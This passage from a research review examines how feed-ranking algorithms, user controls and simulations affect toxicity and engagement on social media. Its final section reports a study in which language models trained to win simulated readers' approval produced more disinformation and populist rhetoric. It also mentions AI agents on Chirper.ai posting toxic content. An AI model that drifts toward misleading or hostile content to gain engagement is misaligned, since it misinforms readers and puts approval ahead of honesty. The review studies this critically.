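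Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall (−0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not make people's experiences significantly worse. A similar feed on Bluesky cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

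### Whether civility costs a platform its users' time

The five rankings together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds. The increase on X suggests that platforms can sometimes have both less toxicity and more engagement, although the first experiment had suggested that they must choose between them.

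The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that people spent less time on Facebook. The later study found an increase in time spent on Twitter, but that increase is well within the first study's estimated range of 2.3 minutes less to 1.6 minutes more.

The experiments also changed the feeds in different ways. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts and let the next posts move up, whereas most of the later rankings promoted or added posts that people might find interesting. Suppose hiding a toxic post reduces someone's time on a platform by 30 seconds, but a good post in its place adds 50 seconds. That person would spend more time on the new feed even if toxicity still attracts attention, as the first study found.

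X may also have had more room for improvement than Facebook. If a company has already tuned its feed to maximise the time people spend on the site, almost any change will reduce that time. But a system that rewards replies can promote arguments that people answer and then leave the site. Bier's admission that angry replies had filled X with ragebait fits this explanation, although it came long after the experiment. However, of the five rankings, only Diverse Approval reduced time on X.

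Stray and colleagues conclude that better rankings need not conflict with the companies' business. That is fair for X but optimistic for the other platforms. The three average effects add up to a loss of 15 seconds a day, and the loss was greatest on Facebook, where in 2022 a thousand advert views cost almost four times as much as on Twitter.

They also expect polarisation to fall further if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones. Politicians and other popular authors would then have a reason to write more constructive posts, because those would reach more people. This is the proposed loop in reverse, and what political parties told Facebook about its 2018 ranking change makes it plausible. But none of these experiments tested this prediction, because none of them affected popular authors. The extension collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, so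 the researchers could at least test whether readers became less toxic, as they did in the first experiment.

### Letting users set the values

Many people would not trust a company or a government to decide which posts a ranking should demote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that leaves the decision to each user. A language model labels posts for 19 basic values, as in Epstein and colleagues' audit of X. The user gives each value a weight, which can be negative, and the system orders the feed by the weighted total.

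The researchers tested the new order on people's own X feeds in two small experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. Participants saw the new order and X's order without labels and had to pick the one that followed their chosen values. They could usually tell when the feed emphasised a single value, but found it harder when they had combined several. The researchers did not measure toxicity or follow participants over time.

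User control would probably help people who want to avoid hostility more than it would change hostile authors. Someone who enjoys attacks on their opponents has no reason to choose to see fewer of them. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted.

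## Models and simulations of the whole loop

No field study has observed every link in the proposed loop at once. Researchers can instead model the whole loop by specifying how readers react, how the ranking responds and what authors do next, then working out the result.

Even a very simple model is informative. Suppose a rise in an author's hostility comes back through the loop as a further rise g times as large, which comes back in turn. For any g between 0 and 1,

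total rise = original rise × (1 + g + g² + …) = original rise / (1 − g)

In the invented example earlier, g was a fiftieth, so the loop would add only 2% to the original rise. If g were a half, the loop would double that rise. If g were 1 or more, hostility would keep growing until something else stopped it. Nobody seems to have measured g on a real platform, and the more detailed models each leave out at least one link in the loop.

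### A ranking that counts clicks and likes

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models how readers and a ranking affect each other. Readers arrive one at a time at a list of ten news articles about the same event. Each reader and each article has a political position, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). Each reader clicks on one article and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing.

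The model has five main variables:

- **β** is how many times likelier readers are to click on an article than on an equally appealing one a place lower.
- **C** is the chance that a reader with a given position picks an article with a given position, leaving rank aside.
- **H** is the chance that the reader then highlights it.
- **η** is the extra popularity an article gains from a highlight.
- **λ** is the degree of personalisation, from 0 to 1.

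The chance of a click is proportional to β^(10 − rank) × C. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each have their own ranking, ordered by points. A clicked article gains 1 point in the ranking for the reader's group, or 1 + η points if the reader highlights it. It gains 1 − λ times as many points in each of the other two rankings.

If η is 100 and λ is 0.5, for example, a right-wing reader who highlights an article adds 101 points to its score in the right-wing group's ranking and 50.5 in each other group's. If λ is 0, everyone sees the same list, and if λ is 1, each group's list depends only on that group's clicks. X's formula uses predicted reactions instead of past ones.

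To estimate how readers behave, D'Ignazi and colleagues showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles on immigration, climate change, vaccination and gender policies in 2025. They estimated β at 1.09, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as an equally appealing one in tenth place (1.09⁹). People preferred articles from their own part of the political spectrum. Those on the far left highlighted about 50% of the articles they clicked on and those on the far right about 47%, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

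In simulations with these estimates, readers chose more extreme articles as either η or λ rose. The gap between what the left and the right read also widened, and personalisation had the larger effect on it. With η at 100, an average click by a far-left reader adds 51 points, compared with 31 to 41 for a moderate or centrist. This modest advantage accumulates because an article that moves up the list attracts more clicks from everyone who sees it.

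A second experiment tested the prediction on 1,534 people, whose clicks changed the list for whoever came next. Some saw a neutral ranking (η and λ both 0) and others a personalised one that rewarded highlights heavily (η = 100, λ = 1). With the personalised ranking, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and centrist articles got 15 to 20% fewer clicks. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. In the list that right-wing readers saw, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

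This is causal evidence that differences in how readily people react can, through a ranking, change what others read. But the experiment changed personalisation and the reward for highlights together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Each topic had three independent sequences of readers per ranking, too few to test for significance by themselves, although the results held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

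The bigger limitation is that the model has a fixed set of articles and no simulated authors who could learn to write more extreme ones. It also measures political position rather than toxicity, though the mechanism would apply to toxic posts if the people who enjoy them react more readily than other readers do.

### Authors who anticipate dislikes

Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, modelled authors instead. Everyone on their imaginary platform reads and can write one post. Users belong to a political majority or minority, and each is permanently toxic or civil. A reader judges a post by this formula:

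reader's utility = −α × (from the other side) − (1 − α) × (toxic) + random taste

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't, and random taste varies evenly between −1 and 1. The weight α is how much readers care about an author's side compared with the author's manners. Readers like a post if its utility is at least 0 and dislike it if the utility is −0.5 or lower. When α is 0.5, the chances are:

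| Post | Like | Dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, from the reader's side | 50% | 25% |
| Toxic, from the reader's side | 25% | 50% |
| Civil, from the other side | 25% | 50% |
| Toxic, from the other side | 0% | 75% |

Authors foresee these reactions and post only if their own utility is positive:

author's utility = survival × reach × (likes − d × dislikes) + random motive

Survival is the chance that moderators leave the post up, and is below 1 only for toxic posts. Reach falls as the number of surviving posts grows, because posts compete for attention. Likes and dislikes are averages per reader. The parameter d is how much a dislike hurts compared with how much a like pleases.

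Stricter moderation removes toxic posts, so civil posts get more readers. Whether this encourages civil authors depends on who the extra readers are. Suppose the majority makes up 60% of users, α is 0.5, and a dislike discourages an author as much as a like encourages them. For every 100 readers, a civil author from the majority can expect 5 more likes than dislikes, while one from the minority can expect 5 more dislikes than likes. A larger audience therefore encourages civil authors from the majority but discourages those from the minority.

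The value of α at which a side's civil authors stop benefiting is

(2 − d) / (2 × opponents' share of users × (1 + d))

With a 60–40 split and d = 1, that is about 0.42 for the minority and 0.63 for the majority, which divides the outcomes into three regions:

- **Below 0.42**, stricter moderation leads civil authors on both sides to post more.
- **Between 0.42 and 0.63**, civil authors in the majority post more and those in the minority post less. This is the "spiral of silence" of the title.
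- **Above 0.63**, civil authors on both sides post less.

In all three regions, fewer toxic posts remain on the platform.

Bao and Liu then assume that toxic readers enjoy attacks on the other side, and so gain extra utility from an ally's toxic post. If that bonus is half of α, the chance of a like in the example rises from 25% to 37.5%. The three regions remain, but toxic authors on both sides post more, and more of their posts stay up. Approval encourages hostility here because Bao and Liu assume that likes motivate authors, so the result cannot confirm Walther's theory. It does show that a group of hostile readers can sustain toxic posting even when most people dislike it.

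Personalisation can have a similar effect. If moderation is weak, showing posts mainly to the author's own side increases toxic content from the minority, because its toxic authors expect less backlash. This supports the earlier concern about ranking systems that show hostile authors' posts to a sympathetic audience.

Non-toxic users never become toxic in the model, though, so it can explain changes in how often hostile people post but not how anyone becomes hostile. Reach in the model does not depend on engagement. The assumption that dislikes discourage authors conflicts with the Gab study, where toxicity rose after dislikes. Bao and Liu report that their main conclusions held in a version where toxic authors enjoy dislikes.

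### A platform of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated users with a language model instead of equations. They gave GPT-4o-mini 500 personas based on respondents to a US election survey and ran the simulated platform for 10,000 steps. At each step, a randomly chosen user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follow links stayed within a political camp. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

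Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise from reposting and following alone, without a recommendation algorithm. However, the basic version of their model did include a simple one, which took half of each user's ten-post timeline from accounts the user did not follow and favoured posts with many reposts.

They also tested six changes. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same number of followers to 1 if one user has them all.

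| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51; partisan users' advantage grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Somewhat less inequality |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links within a camp fell from 92% to 87%; partisan users' advantage shrank; inequality rose slightly |
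| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change in the network; more reposting and following |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

The newest-first version is the better test of their claim because it removes the preference for popular posts. Political sorting and the advantage of partisan users persisted, while inequality fell sharply. Ranking therefore seems to have caused much of the inequality but not the other two problems. The study did not measure toxicity, so it cannot show whether hostile posts would also do well without ranking.

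### Objections to simulated users

Language models may not behave like people. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg themselves reviewed simulations of this kind and found that researchers rarely check them adequately against reality. They argue that language models may make the problem worse, because it is hard to see why a simulated user did something.

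Small design choices can also change a simulation's outcome. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of simulated players choose repeatedly between cooperating and cheating. Rewriting the same personality description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Their simulated social network was less sensitive to design changes. Lengthening the feed from 5 posts to 10 strengthened its echo chambers slightly, and changing how much users remembered made no significant difference. Larooij and Törnberg's basic results also held with two other language models, which makes them more credible.

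Hostility is particularly hard to simulate. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after the researchers tuned the models, a classifier could tell their replies from human ones 70 to 80% of the time, and toxicity was among the most reliable clues. Most of the models were small, and newer ones may do better.

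The prompt can also determine how toxic a simulated user is. According to *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models wrote few toxic replies when they had no examples of a user's posts. When given examples, Gemini models often wrote more toxic replies than the real users did. A researcher's choice of prompt could therefore make a simulated platform more or less hostile before any feedback occurs.

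Simulations may still help researchers choose which changes to test on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news to the feeds of simulated users, who engaged with news more, as people had in an earlier experiment. Moving the added posts to the top of the feed increased engagement with news about sevenfold, but they had no human result to compare with that. People in D'Ignazi and colleagues' first experiment responded only mildly to position, so simulations may exaggerate the effects of ranking.

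### A social network of AI agents

Chirper.ai is a social network where every user is an AI agent with a memory and, in most cases, a written backstory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* analysed 7 million posts that about 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. About 31% of the agents posted something toxic.

Toxic agents were only slightly more likely to follow one another than chance would predict. Assortativity was 0.064, roughly half the figure for people on Twitter. It rose to 0.10 when the comparison included only agents with either no toxic posts or at least four. Some of the difference from Twitter may arise because many toxic posts attacked humans, who had no accounts on the network, so the hostility did not necessarily divide its members into opposing groups.

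Agents that had posted something toxic got more engagement per post than the others. But about 80% of these agents got slightly less engagement on their toxic posts than on their other posts, while the other 20% got far more. If the agents learned from engagement as the learning formula describes, most would become milder and a minority would become more hostile. The study did not test this, and its measure of engagement included views, which don't measure approval.

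The longer two agents had been linked, the more similar their posts became, even when the agents had no backstory. This is consistent with social influence, but the result concerns the posts' topics, not their toxicity.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on approval to study how it changes an author. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different readers, chose between the posts, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning posts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the posts for harmful content.

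| Model | Wins against the untrained model | Posts with disinformation | Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, winners and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

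The abstract reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% figure is Qwen's increase, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which was the largest in the study, whereas Llama's disinformation fell by up to 29%. Some of the disinformation was minor, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

The experiment studied only the posts that models generate. It had no feed ranking or followers, and did not measure toxicity. It shows that rewarding approval can make an author's posts more harmful without anyone intending it, and that the effect depends on the author as well as the audience. People probably learn from likes much less efficiently than a model trained to copy winning posts.

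In a parallel test on election campaign statements, El and Zou came closer to measuring hostility by counting populist rhetoric, such as a warning about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Training on simulated voters' choices raised the share of statements with such rhetoric from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama. Real voters might have chosen differently from the simulated ones. El and Zou tested their results on people only for sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time.
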